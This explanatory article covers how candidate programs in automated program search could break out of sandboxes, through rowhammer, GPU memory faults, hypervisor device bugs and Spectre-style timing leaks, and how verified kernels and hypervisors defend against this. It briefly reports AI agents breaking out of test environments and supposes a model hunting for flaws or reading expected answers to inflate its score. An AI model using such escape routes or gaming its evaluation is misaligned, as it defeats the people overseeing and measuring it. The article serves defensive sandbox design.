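Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* describes in general terms what happens after a fault. A programmer has in mind an intended machine, with a set of states and rules for moving between them, and writes a program that imitates it on a real computer. The computer has many more states than the intended machine. Some represent intended states, and others occur briefly during transitions between them. Dullien calls the rest, which have no meaning in the programmer's design, *weird states*.

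A program that enters a weird state may keep applying its usual operations to data the programmer never expected, so each new input has effects outside the design. Dullien calls the result a *weird machine*. An exploit is a program for this machine, written as inputs, that violates a security property of the intended machine.

Dullien's example is a small program that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password, and releases a secret only for its password. Passwords and secrets are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes *n* requests should have at most an *n* in 2³² chance of getting somebody else's secret. Dullien then allows the attacker to pause the program at any moment and flip any one bit outside the processor's registers. He considers two versions of the program, one that keeps the password-secret pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning each time, and one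 that keeps them in linked lists, where every entry holds the location of the next.

One flip is enough to extract the secret from the linked lists. Dullien proves that a flip gains the attacker almost nothing against the array, because an attacker who cannot flip bits could do just as well with at most 10,000 extra requests, a small number compared with the more than four billion possible passwords. Every stored bit in the array belongs to a password or a secret, so a flip only turns one ordinary value into another. In the linked version, a flip can redirect a link, and the program then reads a secret as if it were a password.

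The proof covers a toy computer, a single flip, and program code that the attacker cannot alter, whereas real computers keep their code in the same DRAM as their data. Even so, the comparison counts against pure languages. Haskell's ordinary lists are linked lists, and a postponed calculation contains a pointer to the code that will carry it out, so a running Haskell program holds a lot of the kind of data that makes a flip dangerous.

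### Can a pure program produce the access pattern?

A pure program can't change existing data, but rowhammer doesn't require it to. Kim and colleagues produced errors with repeated reads as well as repeated writes. Writes were less effective, because a memory row takes longer to close after a write than after a read. Making data immutable therefore doesn't, by itself, prevent rowhammer.

The difficulty is getting enough reads to the right place. *GPUHammer* lists four requirements for an attack. Every access must miss the cache and reach DRAM. The accesses must alternate between rows in the same bank, so that each one forces an activation. They must also be fast enough to reach the threshold before the next refresh, and they must get past any defence built into the chip.

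A pure language makes most of this difficult. A pure expression always has the same value, so the compiler may calculate it once and reuse the result, and repeated reads may not appear in the compiled code. The memory allocator decides where data goes without exposing the addresses to the program. Many pure languages also have a garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory and may move the remaining data while the program runs. A program that cannot learn or control addresses has trouble picking two rows in the same memory bank.

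Caches are a further obstacle. Suppose a processor has an 8-megabyte cache and memory delivers 10 gigabytes a second. A program that repeatedly reads through an array slightly larger than the cache finishes about 80 passes in 64 milliseconds. If each pass activates a row once, that row gets about 80 activations, compared with the 139,000 needed to cause faults in the weakest DDR3 module or the 10,000 for DDR4. To reach those counts, a program has to concentrate its accesses on a few rows and keep pushing those rows' data out of the cache, rather than simply process a lot of data.

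Google tried to prevent these faults in Native Client by restricting the language. The exploits of 2015 relied on a processor instruction that removes data from the cache, so Google banned that instruction from Native Client programs, the same kind of measure as leaving `unsafePerformIO` out of a search's building blocks. *Rowhammer.js* (Gruss, Maurice and Mangard, 2015) then showed that a program can flip bits without the instruction, because reading other addresses in a suitable order pushes the data out of the cache quickly enough. The attack was written in JavaScript, which runs in a browser sandbox and has no pointers and no way to ask for an address.

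The attack worked only on vulnerable memory, and some of the test machines were vulnerable only at a reduced refresh rate. The program needed large arrays, and the operating system had to store them in large continuous blocks of physical memory so that a position in the array revealed part of the physical address. The order of the reads also had to suit the processor's undocumented rules for replacing data in the cache. The team found good orders by testing 18,293 of them on machines they controlled, which took more than six days.

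Gruss and colleagues conclude that the technique works in any language and runtime that can produce a fast stream of memory accesses. Browsers were still a target a decade later. Posthammer, a 2025 paper that Jattke co-wrote with two others, describes a browser-based attack.

Pure languages differ greatly in how closely they meet these conditions. Ullrich and Hack's candidates work only in registers, so they cannot hammer memory. The language of the spread example does use memory, but it has no loops and its inputs are three numbers long, so all the data stays in the cache. A pure language with large read-only arrays, computed indices and fast compiled loops is much more like JavaScript. A candidate in such a language could read distant elements in a repeating order, and the definition of purity would not rule this out. This is an inference from the JavaScript result, since Gruss and colleagues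 did not test a pure language.

A small step budget helps. If each step makes at most one memory access, a run of fewer than 10,000 steps cannot reach the DDR4 minimum on its own. But the effect on the cells depends on all activations since their last refresh, including those from earlier runs. An evaluator that times a short candidate by repeating it thousands of times in a row can therefore reach the minimum even if each run stays within the budget.

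### Error correction and refresh

*Error-correcting memory* stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual scheme corrects one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detects two. Three or more can go unnoticed, and the scheme may change the word to a different wrong value. In one of the worst modules Kim and colleagues tested, about 9.7 million words had one flipped bit, 181,856 had two, 2,248 had three and 18 had four. Error correction would have repaired 98 percent of these damaged words, but not the other 184,000 or so.

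Another defence is to refresh more often, so that victims have less time to leak. It works, but the worst DDR3 module needed a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds, almost eight times the normal rate, and memory is unavailable to programs while it refreshes. Kim and colleagues preferred to refresh only the rows at risk, chosen by chance. In their scheme, each activation has a small probability *p* of also refreshing a neighbouring row. The probability that a given neighbour gets no such refresh during *N* activations is

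(1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the probability is about 10⁻⁶⁰ for 139,000 activations, which is negligible. It rises to about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 activations and about 1 in 120 for 4,800, at which point an attacker who can try repeatedly would soon succeed. So *p* has to rise as cells become more sensitive, which reduces speed somewhat.

Manufacturers adopted *targeted refresh* instead, starting with DDR4. The chip uses a tracker to find rows with many activations, then refreshes their neighbours. However, according to *Loaded Dice* (2026), these trackers typically have room for only 4 to 28 of the tens of thousands of rows in each bank. Researchers defeated them on DDR4 by spreading activations over more rows than the tracker can follow.

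DDR5 at first seemed more resistant to these attacks. *TFL* (2026) reports that ZenHammer, the first attack on it, worked on only one of ten modules. Later analyses attributed the improvement to more frequent refreshing and better hidden defences, not to sturdier cells. In *Phoenix* (2026), Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues then worked out how the new targeted refresh operates and flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested. They gained full control of a desktop computer's operating system in as little as 109 seconds. All 15 modules came from SK Hynix, so the result may not hold for other manufacturers. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack but slowed the computer by 8.4 percent.

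Counting activations properly would remove the tracker's weakness. DDR5 already includes an optional feature in which the processor counts activations in each bank and gives the chip extra time to refresh victims, but Jattke found that none of three Intel and AMD processors used it. A stronger version, *per-row activation counting*, keeps a count for every row and alerts the system when one gets too high. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes it as an approved standard that current DDR5 systems do not support. *PVAC* (2026) explains that because a victim can have aggressors on both sides, a chip that counts per aggressor must raise the alarm well before any single row's count reaches the number of disturbances a victim can survive.

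### Graphics processors

Many program searches now run their candidates on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. The candidates are usually written in a low-level language with direct control over memory, so the obstacles that a pure language presents don't apply.

*GPUHammer* was the first successful attack on a separate graphics card. It flipped only eight bits in the four banks tested on an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off, but one well-placed flip lowered the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percent. NVIDIA advised customers to turn error correction on. Doing so can reduce speed by up to 10 percent and takes up about 6 percent of the memory, and Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, found two cloud providers that left it off by default. Their own attack, also with error correction off, corrupted the tables that record which memory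 each GPU program may use, then took over the GPU's driver software and, through it, the whole computer. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that two other attacks exposed weaknesses in most of the 25 cards tested with GDDR6 memory. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory resisted the attacks.

After these results, error correction seemed a sufficient defence for GPUs, mainly because flips were so rare. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more flips by concentrating activations on the aggressor rows. On four NVIDIA models they produced between 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. Nearly all were isolated single flips, which error correction repairs. Among the roughly 189,000 flips they recorded, only 387 pairs and 2 triples fell within a single protected block of 16 bytes.

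With error correction on, the few remaining flips still caused an uncorrectable error on an A6000 about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. Lin and colleagues also gained control of the system. Triple flips could pass as valid data. After the card detected a double flip, it took about 10 milliseconds to shut down, and programs could still use the damaged data during that time.

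Error correction is still worth having for a program search. It prevents most accidental faults, and the card counts corrected errors, so an engineer can notice when a batch of candidates causes an unusual number of them.

### Are these attacks only a laboratory matter?

Sceptics in debates about AI safety say that people treat rowhammer as a decisive argument. They say researchers have reproduced the effect dozens of times, but nobody has publicly documented a criminal using it. They argue that the attacks need exactly the right hardware, a great deal of preparation, and a victim who is already running the attacker's code, so the sensible response is not to run code from strangers. They add that one kind of hardware flaw cannot show that secure software is impossible.

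The record of actual use supports them. OffSeq's *Three Rowhammer attacks targeting GDDR6* lists no known exploits outside research for *GPUBreach* and the two other GPU attacks of that spring. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls this kind of operation complex and largely theoretical. But the absence of known crimes is weak evidence about what is possible, because criminals can usually get in through ordinary software bugs with much less work.

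Rowhammer is less confined to the laboratory than it was. Phoenix worked on an off-the-shelf workstation, and three of the four GPU models in the *GPUThor* study were rented from cloud providers. The necessary expertise is still rare. Google notes that an attacker needs a deep understanding of the particular memory system, and every attack described here began with months of specialised research or built on someone else's.

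The advice not to run strangers' code doesn't help program search, which works by running code that nobody has read. The sceptics' point about preparation still applies, because a blind search has no information about banks, refresh schedules or cache rules. Automated trial can find effective patterns, as Jattke's Blacksmith tool did on DDR4, but Blacksmith was designed to find flipped bits. Whether a search with another goal would favour patterns that flip bits depends on its feedback loop.

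Rowhammer does not defeat every sandbox. It cannot affect candidates that stay in registers, and it is very unlikely with small inputs that stay in the cache. The risk is greater for candidates that run long loops over large arrays, and greater still for GPU programs on cards without error correction. Even there, a corrupted result is much more likely than an escape, because any badly placed bit flip can spoil a result, while an escape requires the right bit to flip and a program that can exploit it.

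## Virtual machines and how programs escape them

Escaping a sandbox through a memory fault is rare and difficult. Exploiting a bug in the software that enforces the boundary is usually easier, and a virtual machine can expose a lot of software to a candidate program.

### From the guest to the hypervisor and back

The operating system and programs inside a virtual machine are the *guest*. The real computer, with its own operating system, is the *host*. Most guest instructions run directly on the real processor, so adding two registers works the same inside a virtual machine as outside it. The processor also translates every memory address the guest uses through a table that only the hypervisor can change, so the guest can't address memory that isn't in the table.

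The hypervisor's own code runs when the guest attempts a *privileged operation*, one that would affect the real machine. Suppose a candidate saves a file:

1. The candidate asks the guest's operating system to write the file, and the operating system passes the request to its disk driver.
2. The driver writes a command to the address where a disk controller would normally be. The hypervisor has left that address out of the table, so the processor *traps*: it stops the guest, saves the guest's state, records the reason, and switches to the hypervisor.
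3. The hypervisor reads the reason and checks the request. For example, the command must refer to a block that lies within the virtual disk.
4. The hypervisor *emulates* the disk, often by writing the data to an ordinary file on the host that stands in for it.
5. The hypervisor puts the disk's reply where the guest expects it, moves the guest on to its next instruction, and tells the processor to resume.

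KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, handles the traps and the memory table, and passes most device requests to a program such as QEMU, which imitates disks, network cards and other hardware. QEMU runs as an ordinary process on the host.

A candidate program that sorts three numbers in registers attempts no privileged operations, so the hypervisor's code runs during the sort only if the host interrupts the program, for instance to enforce a time limit.

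### Containers and WebAssembly

A *container* is an ordinary process on the host with a restricted view of the system. The host's *kernel*, the privileged core of its operating system, gives the process its own files and network and hides programs outside the container. Containers start quickly because they need no second operating system. But a candidate in a container sends its requests directly to the host's kernel, which accepts several hundred kinds. The operator can block many of them, but a bug in any of the others may allow an escape. A public list of flaws that the AI company Anthropic found with its Claude models includes two in the Linux kernel that could give an unprivileged program administrator rights. Another flaw on the list, in the container-starting program runc, could let a container image write to the host's files.

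*WebAssembly* is a compact instruction format that browsers and servers use to run untrusted code. A WebAssembly candidate can run inside the evaluator's own process, where a runtime translates it into machine code and confines its memory accesses to an array reserved for it. The candidate can call only the outside functions that the evaluator provides. If the evaluator provides none, the candidate can compute a result but has no function for reading files or the clock, much as in a pure language. However, the runtime's compiler is then part of the trusted base, and a single missing check on a memory access could let the candidate write into the evaluator's memory.

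A container shares the host's kernel. A candidate program compiled to WebAssembly shares a process with the evaluator but need not have access to the kernel. A virtual machine shares only the hardware and the hypervisor, including the programs that emulate its devices. WebAssembly suits a search for formulas better than a search for fast sorting routines, because its compiler chooses the final machine instructions. An engineer can also run WebAssembly inside a virtual machine, so that an escape requires a flaw in both.

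### Why escapes usually go through devices

To exploit a bug in a hypervisor, a guest has to make the faulty code run on data the guest controls. Ordinary arithmetic doesn't run the hypervisor's code, and the processor checks memory addresses in hardware. Emulated devices provide many more opportunities. Each is a program that accepts commands from the guest, tracks unfinished ones, and copies data of varying lengths. Some imitate hardware that hardly anyone has used for decades.

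VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy-disk controller, became public in May 2015. QEMU stored incoming commands in a fixed-size buffer and used a counter to mark the next free position. The counter normally returned to zero after each command, but in some cases it didn't, and QEMU never compared it with the size of the buffer. A guest could therefore write past the end of the buffer into other parts of QEMU's memory, a flaw called a *buffer overflow*. According to *VENOM, don't get bitten* (Matousek, 2015), the guest could at worst take control of the host with full administrator rights. Red Hat, the Linux company that published the article, believed at the time that this was possible but had not seen a working exploit.

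VENOM affected QEMU guests under KVM on ordinary PC processors, and guests of the Xen hypervisor in the mode that emulates a full PC. CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, listed Microsoft's Hyper-V and VMware as unaffected. An update to QEMU fixed the flaw. Some hosts already had a second barrier, because QEMU is a process that the host can confine. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that Ubuntu's standard tools ran QEMU under a separate user account, with a security profile that limited what QEMU could reach.

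A more recent flaw affected Firecracker, a small hypervisor that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, designed to run many customers' code on one machine. A guest and a virtual device exchange requests through a queue in memory, and agree on the queue's size before the device starts. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) reports that the guest could change the queue's settings after the device had started, which could make Firecracker write outside the intended memory. A guest with administrator rights could crash the Firecracker process or, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, possibly run code on the host.

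The flaw affected Firecracker versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, on both x86 and Arm processors. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed it. AWS credits Anthropic with reporting it and says none of its own services were affected. The faulty code handled a faster way of connecting virtual devices that was off by default, so only users who had turned it on were exposed. VENOM was harder to avoid because QEMU gave guests a floppy controller even when their owners had not configured a floppy drive.

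Some escapes don't require a device. Januscape, which became public in July 2026, is a flaw in KVM's support for *nested virtualization*, which means running one virtual machine inside another. KVM could keep using memory after releasing it. Ubuntu reports that a published demonstration crashes the host from inside a guest, and that some people say a full exploit exists. The permanent fix is to update the host's kernel, but according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, turning off nested virtualization also protects the host.

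### A candidate that needs almost nothing

The sorting candidate can do without most of what a virtual machine normally provides.

| Interface | Usual purpose | Does the candidate need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | Reaching other computers | No |
| Disk | Loading the operating system and storing files | No, if the host puts the candidate directly into memory |
| Display and keyboard | Interacting with a person | No |
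| Clock and timers | Telling the time and switching between programs | No, since the evaluator times the run from outside |
| Floppy controller and other old hardware | Running old software | No |
| Nested virtualization | Running further virtual machines | No |
| Interrupt controller | Telling the guest that a device needs attention | No, once the devices are gone |
| Memory table | Separating guest memory from host memory | Yes, but the host can fill it in once, before the run |
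| Signal that the run has ended | Returning control to the evaluator | Yes |

Removing the disk also removes the code that interprets disk formats. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026) describes a flaw in Cloud Hypervisor's version of that code that let a guest read host files. Removing the display would have protected against a flaw in VirtualBox, a desktop hypervisor, whose virtual graphics device used an object without checking that it still existed, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Oracle VirtualBox VMSVGA Use-After-Free Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026). The removals in the table also rule out VENOM and Januscape, provided the engineer removes the code or makes it unreachable. Leaving a device out of the configuration may not be enough, as VENOM showed.

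Many processors let a program read a cycle counter with an ordinary instruction. The hypervisor must also configure the processor to trap that instruction if it is to control the program's access to the clock.

After these removals, the evaluator writes three 32-bit numbers (12 bytes) into the candidate's memory, starts the run, and reads 12 bytes back when it ends. Any 12 bytes can be read as three numbers, so the evaluator needs no complicated code to interpret the output. The host must also be able to stop a candidate that never signals the end of its run.

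VENOM, Januscape and the flaws in Firecracker and VirtualBox all required privileged access inside the guest. An ordinary program would normally have to take over the guest's operating system to get that access. If an engineer removes the operating system and runs the candidate with full privileges, that first barrier is gone. The engineer should restore it with a few lines of setup code that switch the processor to its unprivileged mode before the candidate starts.

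Many searches need more interfaces than this. Code for a graphics processor needs that processor and its driver, the software that the GPUBreach attack took over. An agent that looks things up needs a network. Even these searches don't need a display, a floppy controller or nested virtualization, so the engineer can leave those out.

### What the seL4 proof covers

A small boundary is also easier to prove correct. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, meaning it keeps only basic functions such as memory protection and message passing in privileged code and runs device drivers as ordinary programs. Its verified part is about 10,000 lines of code.

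*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof as a chain of descriptions, each more detailed than the last. The first states what every operation should do. The second, which a tool translated from a Haskell prototype, states how. The third is the program itself, which the team rewrote by hand in C, partly because Haskell's runtime is much larger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify. For each step, the team proved *refinement*, meaning that the less detailed version allows everything the more detailed one can do. A further proof extends the chain from C to the machine code, so the guarantee no longer depends on the compiler.

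The theorems built on this chain concern isolation. *Integrity* means a program cannot change data without authorisation, and *confidentiality* means it cannot learn information without authorisation. The seL4 project also lists *availability*, which means one program cannot interfere with another's access to resources. These theorems hold only if the system is set up correctly. If the engineer puts a candidate and the evaluator in separate components and gives the candidate no write access to the evaluator's memory, integrity guarantees that no sequence of requests to the kernel lets the candidate change its score there.

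Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took 20.5. About 9 of those went into general tools and 11 into work specific to seL4. The security proofs took another 4.1 person-years and the machine-code proof took 2. Together, the proofs took about 12 times as much work as building the kernel. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar team could build a new kernel and prove it correct in 8 person-years. Later changes can also take a lot of work to verify, and one large set of new features took up to 2 person-years.

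Verification of the C code found 144 defects, in addition to the 16 that students' projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some could crash the kernel or create security holes. The project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since the team finished that proof in 2009.

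seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains in the trusted base. It includes about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the code that manages caches. The hardware must work as its formal model predicts, and devices that write directly to memory must be absent or behave properly. The confidentiality theorem does not cover information that leaks through timing. Memory faults, including those from rowhammer, also fall outside the proof.

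The seL4 project has found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code. It has also found defects in configurations that the proofs don't cover, such as the one that uses Intel's hardware support for virtual machines. An engineer who chooses seL4 for its proofs therefore needs to check that they cover the processor and features the evaluator will use.

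### Verified hypervisors

A full hypervisor contains far more code than seL4. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by dividing KVM into a small core and untrusted services. The core enforces the separation between virtual machines, so verifying it alone is enough to prove security properties of the whole hypervisor.

AWS has since put a similar design into commercial use. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that runs beneath the company's main hypervisor and controls access to virtual machines' memory and processor state. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports about 260,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs showing that the program preserves confidentiality and integrity, behaves as specified, finishes every operation and makes no memory errors. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this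 program and cannot read customers' data directly, so a bug there should be much less dangerous than VENOM was in QEMU.

Mulligan wrote that the correctness proof covered all operations, but Saidi later wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covered only the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The proofs also assume that the hardware works and that the compiler for Rust, the language the program is written in, is correct. At the time of Saidi's article, AWS planned to let outside parties inspect the code and proofs but had not yet done so.

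### Faster flaw-finding and cheaper proofs

AI now finds flaws in this kind of software faster than people fix them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 629. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without that review. The AI's severity ratings are less reliable. It overstated the severity of 13 of 27 findings discussed in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

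Newer models are also much better at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, in which models received the source code but no hint of what was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the newest models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. Of the nine bugs no model recalled, they found zero, one and five respectively.

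In separate tests, Anthropic found new flaws in the Rust compiler and the Linux eBPF verifier, two programs that other software relies on for safety. The Nitro proofs rely on the Rust compiler being correct, although the report gives no evidence that the compiler flaw affects Nitro. The eBPF verifier checks small programs before they run inside the kernel, so a flaw in it may let an unsafe program through.

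AI is also making proofs easier to produce. Martin Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), argues that language models are well suited to the work because a small, reliable proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. A separate tool, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also fixed bugs it found and proved the corrected versions safe. One of those bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input.

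The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But they cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use, in a simulated Linux environment. Proving that a library won't crash is also a much weaker result than proving that a kernel isolates its programs. The project is good evidence that AI can produce many simple proofs cheaply, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for a hypervisor, which has to manage several processors and real devices at once.

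Proofs have held up well against automated attack. The blog kirancodes describes using a Claude agent to look for flaws in lean-zip, a compression program with proofs in the language Lean. More than 105 million test runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. As with seL4, the flaws were in code that the proofs did not cover. The tests revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's own runtime and a way to disable lean-zip through an unverified part.

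For now, flaw-finding has the advantage, since one flaw can be enough for an escape and most of the reported ones remain unfixed. This matters little for a blind search, which doesn't read source code and can only find a flaw by chance, but more when a language model proposes the candidates. A capable model could look for flaws itself, and AI agents broke out of several test environments in 2026. Easier proofs help most when the boundary is small. Nobody is likely to prove all of QEMU correct soon, but a sandbox that only fills in a memory table, starts a candidate and copies out 12 bytes is a much more realistic target.

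## Timing and speculative execution

seL4's confidentiality theorem leaves out timing, which is a large omission because most of the features that make a modern processor fast also make its speed depend on what it did earlier.

### What a cache reveals

A cache stores data in small blocks called *lines*, often of 64 bytes. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) puts a read from the fastest cache at about 3 clock cycles and a read from the next cache at 12 or more. On a 3-gigahertz processor, a nine-cycle difference is 3 nanoseconds. Reading from main memory takes much longer.

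Programs that share a processor usually share some of its caches, and each program's data pushes out some of the others'. In a cache with only four places, an observing program could fill all four with its own data and wait while another program runs. If the observer's data in the third place is then slow to read and the rest is fast, the other program has probably used data that belongs in the third place. The observer has then learned part of that data's address without reading the data itself.

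The pattern of memory addresses a program accesses can be enough to reveal a secret. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) reproduced an attack on GnuPG, an encryption program. One process repeatedly decrypted a file while a second process, on another core, monitored a cache that both cores shared. The decryption code called its squaring routine at intervals that depended on the secret key, long for a 1 and short for a 0. The second process could detect each call from a change in the cache, so it could work out the key from the intervals.

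One candidate's run also affects the next through the cache, even when there are no secrets to leak. If the first run leaves the test inputs in the cache, the next candidate can read them faster.

### Who measures the time

If a candidate program has a clock, it can time its own reads, and those timings can reveal information about its surroundings, such as which data another program has used. An observer can also learn about the candidate and its input by timing it, even if the candidate has no clock.

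Suppose an observer rounds each running time to one of 1,024 values. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, one running time can carry at most

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

A running time with 1,024 possible values carries 10 bits only if all the values are equally likely and the measurement has no noise. If noise spreads each time over 16 neighbouring values, the observer can distinguish only about 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64 different times, which is 6 bits. A million noiseless runs could carry up to 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

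The input may further limit how much a program's running time can reveal. For example, three different numbers have six possible orderings, so if a sorting routine's running time depends only on their order, it reveals at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits about them. An evaluator that chose the test inputs already knows their order, so this leak matters only if the inputs are private and someone else can see the running time.

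An outside observer can still learn from how long a candidate program runs, even if the program itself has no access to a clock. Making every run take the same time prevents this, but it would also erase the differences in speed that a search for fast sorting routines must measure.

### Running ahead of a bounds check

Programs are full of *branches*, points where the next instruction depends on a condition. The data needed to test the condition may still be on its way from main memory, and waiting for it would waste a lot of time. As *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes, fast processors avoid this wait through *speculative execution*. The processor saves its registers, guesses which way the branch will go, and runs ahead. If the guess was right, it keeps the results. Otherwise it restores the saved registers and takes the other path, having lost little more time than it would have by waiting.

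Restoring the registers does not restore the cache. The following function shows why this matters:

```
function lookup(i):
    if i < length(list):
        x = list[i]
        return table[x]
    else:
        return 0
```

Suppose the list has four elements, numbered 0 to 3, and that the evaluator keeps the number 6 in the place where element 9 would be if the list were longer. By the rules of the language, `lookup(9)` returns 0 and never reads that place. A real processor may do the following:

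1. The list's length isn't in the cache, so the processor cannot yet test the condition.
2. Recent calls all had valid positions, so it guesses that this one does too.
3. Running ahead, it reads the 6 and then reads `table[6]`, which brings that entry into the cache.
4. The length arrives and the test fails. The processor discards *x* and returns 0.

`table[6]` is now in the cache, even though the function returned the correct answer and the compiler made no mistake. If the other entries are not cached and each entry has its own cache line, a program that can time its reads will find that entry 6 is faster to read than the rest. It can then infer the number that the bounds check was supposed to protect.

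Flaws of this kind, called *Spectre* flaws, let a program read data but not change it, because the processor discards anything it calculated after a wrong guess. A candidate therefore can't use one to overwrite its score, but it might use one to read the expected answers if the evaluator keeps them in the same process. Ullrich and Hack's sorting candidates have no branches or memory reads, so they can't leak data this way.

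### Why type checking cannot keep a secret

Mcilroy and colleagues worked on V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It had relied on checks like the one in `lookup` to keep untrusted programs away from other data in the same process. They concluded that on most processors of the time, and in most languages with a timer, a program that passes every type check can still read all the memory of its process.

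A processor's instructions describe its visible state, which consists of registers and memory. The processor also has a hidden state, which includes the contents of the caches and the record of past branches that it uses to predict later ones. Many hidden states correspond to the same visible state, and a proof about types covers only the visible one. Optimisations make running time depend on the hidden state, so a program with a clock can extract information about it.

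A coarse clock is enough, because a program can repeat an operation until the differences add up. If a clock advances once every 1,000 nanoseconds and the cache makes a difference of 3 nanoseconds, then

1,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 334 repetitions

produce a difference of one full tick. Mcilroy and colleagues argue that this works for nearly every optimisation. One that stopped working after a fixed number of uses would hardly speed up a long program, so useful optimisations are ones that a program can trigger again and again.

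The team's test programs leaked more than 1,000 bytes per second in C++, using the processor's cycle counter, with 99.99 percent accuracy. In JavaScript, with a low-resolution timer, they leaked more than 10 bytes per second. Even at the slower rate, a four-byte answer would leak in less than half a second.

Mcilroy and colleagues also added several defences to V8 and measured how much they slowed a standard JavaScript benchmark:

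| Defence | Effect on running time |
|---|---|
| Stop speculation at every branch | 2.8 times as long |
| Replace jumps whose destination the processor has to guess | 1.52 times as long |
| Mask array positions | 10 percent longer |
| Mask every read that depends on a check | 19 percent longer |

*Masking* uses arithmetic to replace a forbidden position with a harmless one. In the example, the compiler would multiply *i* by 1 if it is within the list and by 0 if it isn't. The processor cannot guess the result of the multiplication as it guesses a branch, so even when it runs ahead, it reads element 0 instead of the evaluator's 6. The team proved that the most thorough form of masking works against wrongly guessed branches in a simplified model of a processor. In practice it was fragile, and an optimisation that an engineer later added to V8's compiler unintentionally removed some of the protections.

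In another Spectre flaw, which doesn't require a branch, a processor may predict that a read is unrelated to an earlier, unfinished write, and so use a value that the write is about to replace. The program then briefly works with out-of-date data, perhaps treating an ordinary number as an address. McIlroy and colleagues found no effective software defence against this. Their attack worked between 0.01 and 20 percent of the time, so it is better evidence that masking is incomplete than that the flaw is easy to exploit. Chrome stopped relying on the language to isolate websites and moved them into separate processes.

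One can still prove that a particular program is safe. *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) presents a method that rewrites a program so that the processor's wrong guesses become ordinary steps in the code. The original is safe under speculation exactly when the rewritten version is *constant-time*, meaning that secrets affect neither its branches nor the memory addresses it uses. The method also covers reads of out-of-date data. Because each program would need its own analysis, the method would be better suited to a small piece of evaluator code that handles secrets than to a search that produces millions of candidates.

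### Making a clock out of something else

McIlroy and colleagues' conclusion applies to languages with a timer, but removing the timer isn't enough if a program can do two things at once, because it can then make its own. One part of the program repeatedly adds 1 to a shared number, and another reads the number before and after an operation. The difference shows how long the operation took. In JavaScript this was precise enough to distinguish a cached read from an uncached one, so Chrome disabled the feature that let parallel tasks share memory.

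An operation that runs two calculations side by side and returns the result of whichever finishes first would reveal timing, even without returning a time measurement. A pure language has to exclude such an operation because its result depends on more than its arguments.

A program can also use messages in place of a clock. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript on its servers, puts thousands of customers' programs in one process because separate processes take longer to start and to switch between. To guard against Spectre, Cloudflare froze the clock while a program was computing and disallowed parallel tasks and shared memory. It also monitored programs for suspicious behaviour and moved any that showed it into separate processes.

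Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, defeated these measures on the live service, attacking only their own programs. Their attacking program exchanged messages with an external timer and used repetition to make cache timing differences large enough to detect despite network delays. Timers more than 1,200 kilometres away still gave a resolution of hundreds of microseconds. The attack read a login token from another program at up to 12 bits per second, with 99.16 percent accuracy. An earlier published attack had managed 120 bits per hour, 360 times slower.

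The monitoring failed partly because its designers expected any attack to need many separate runs. Schwarzl and colleagues kept a single run going for more than 20 hours, and their message traffic disguised the signs the monitor was designed to detect. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. It has since improved the monitoring, limited which addresses a program can reach during speculation, and used a hardware feature to protect each customer's memory with a separate key.

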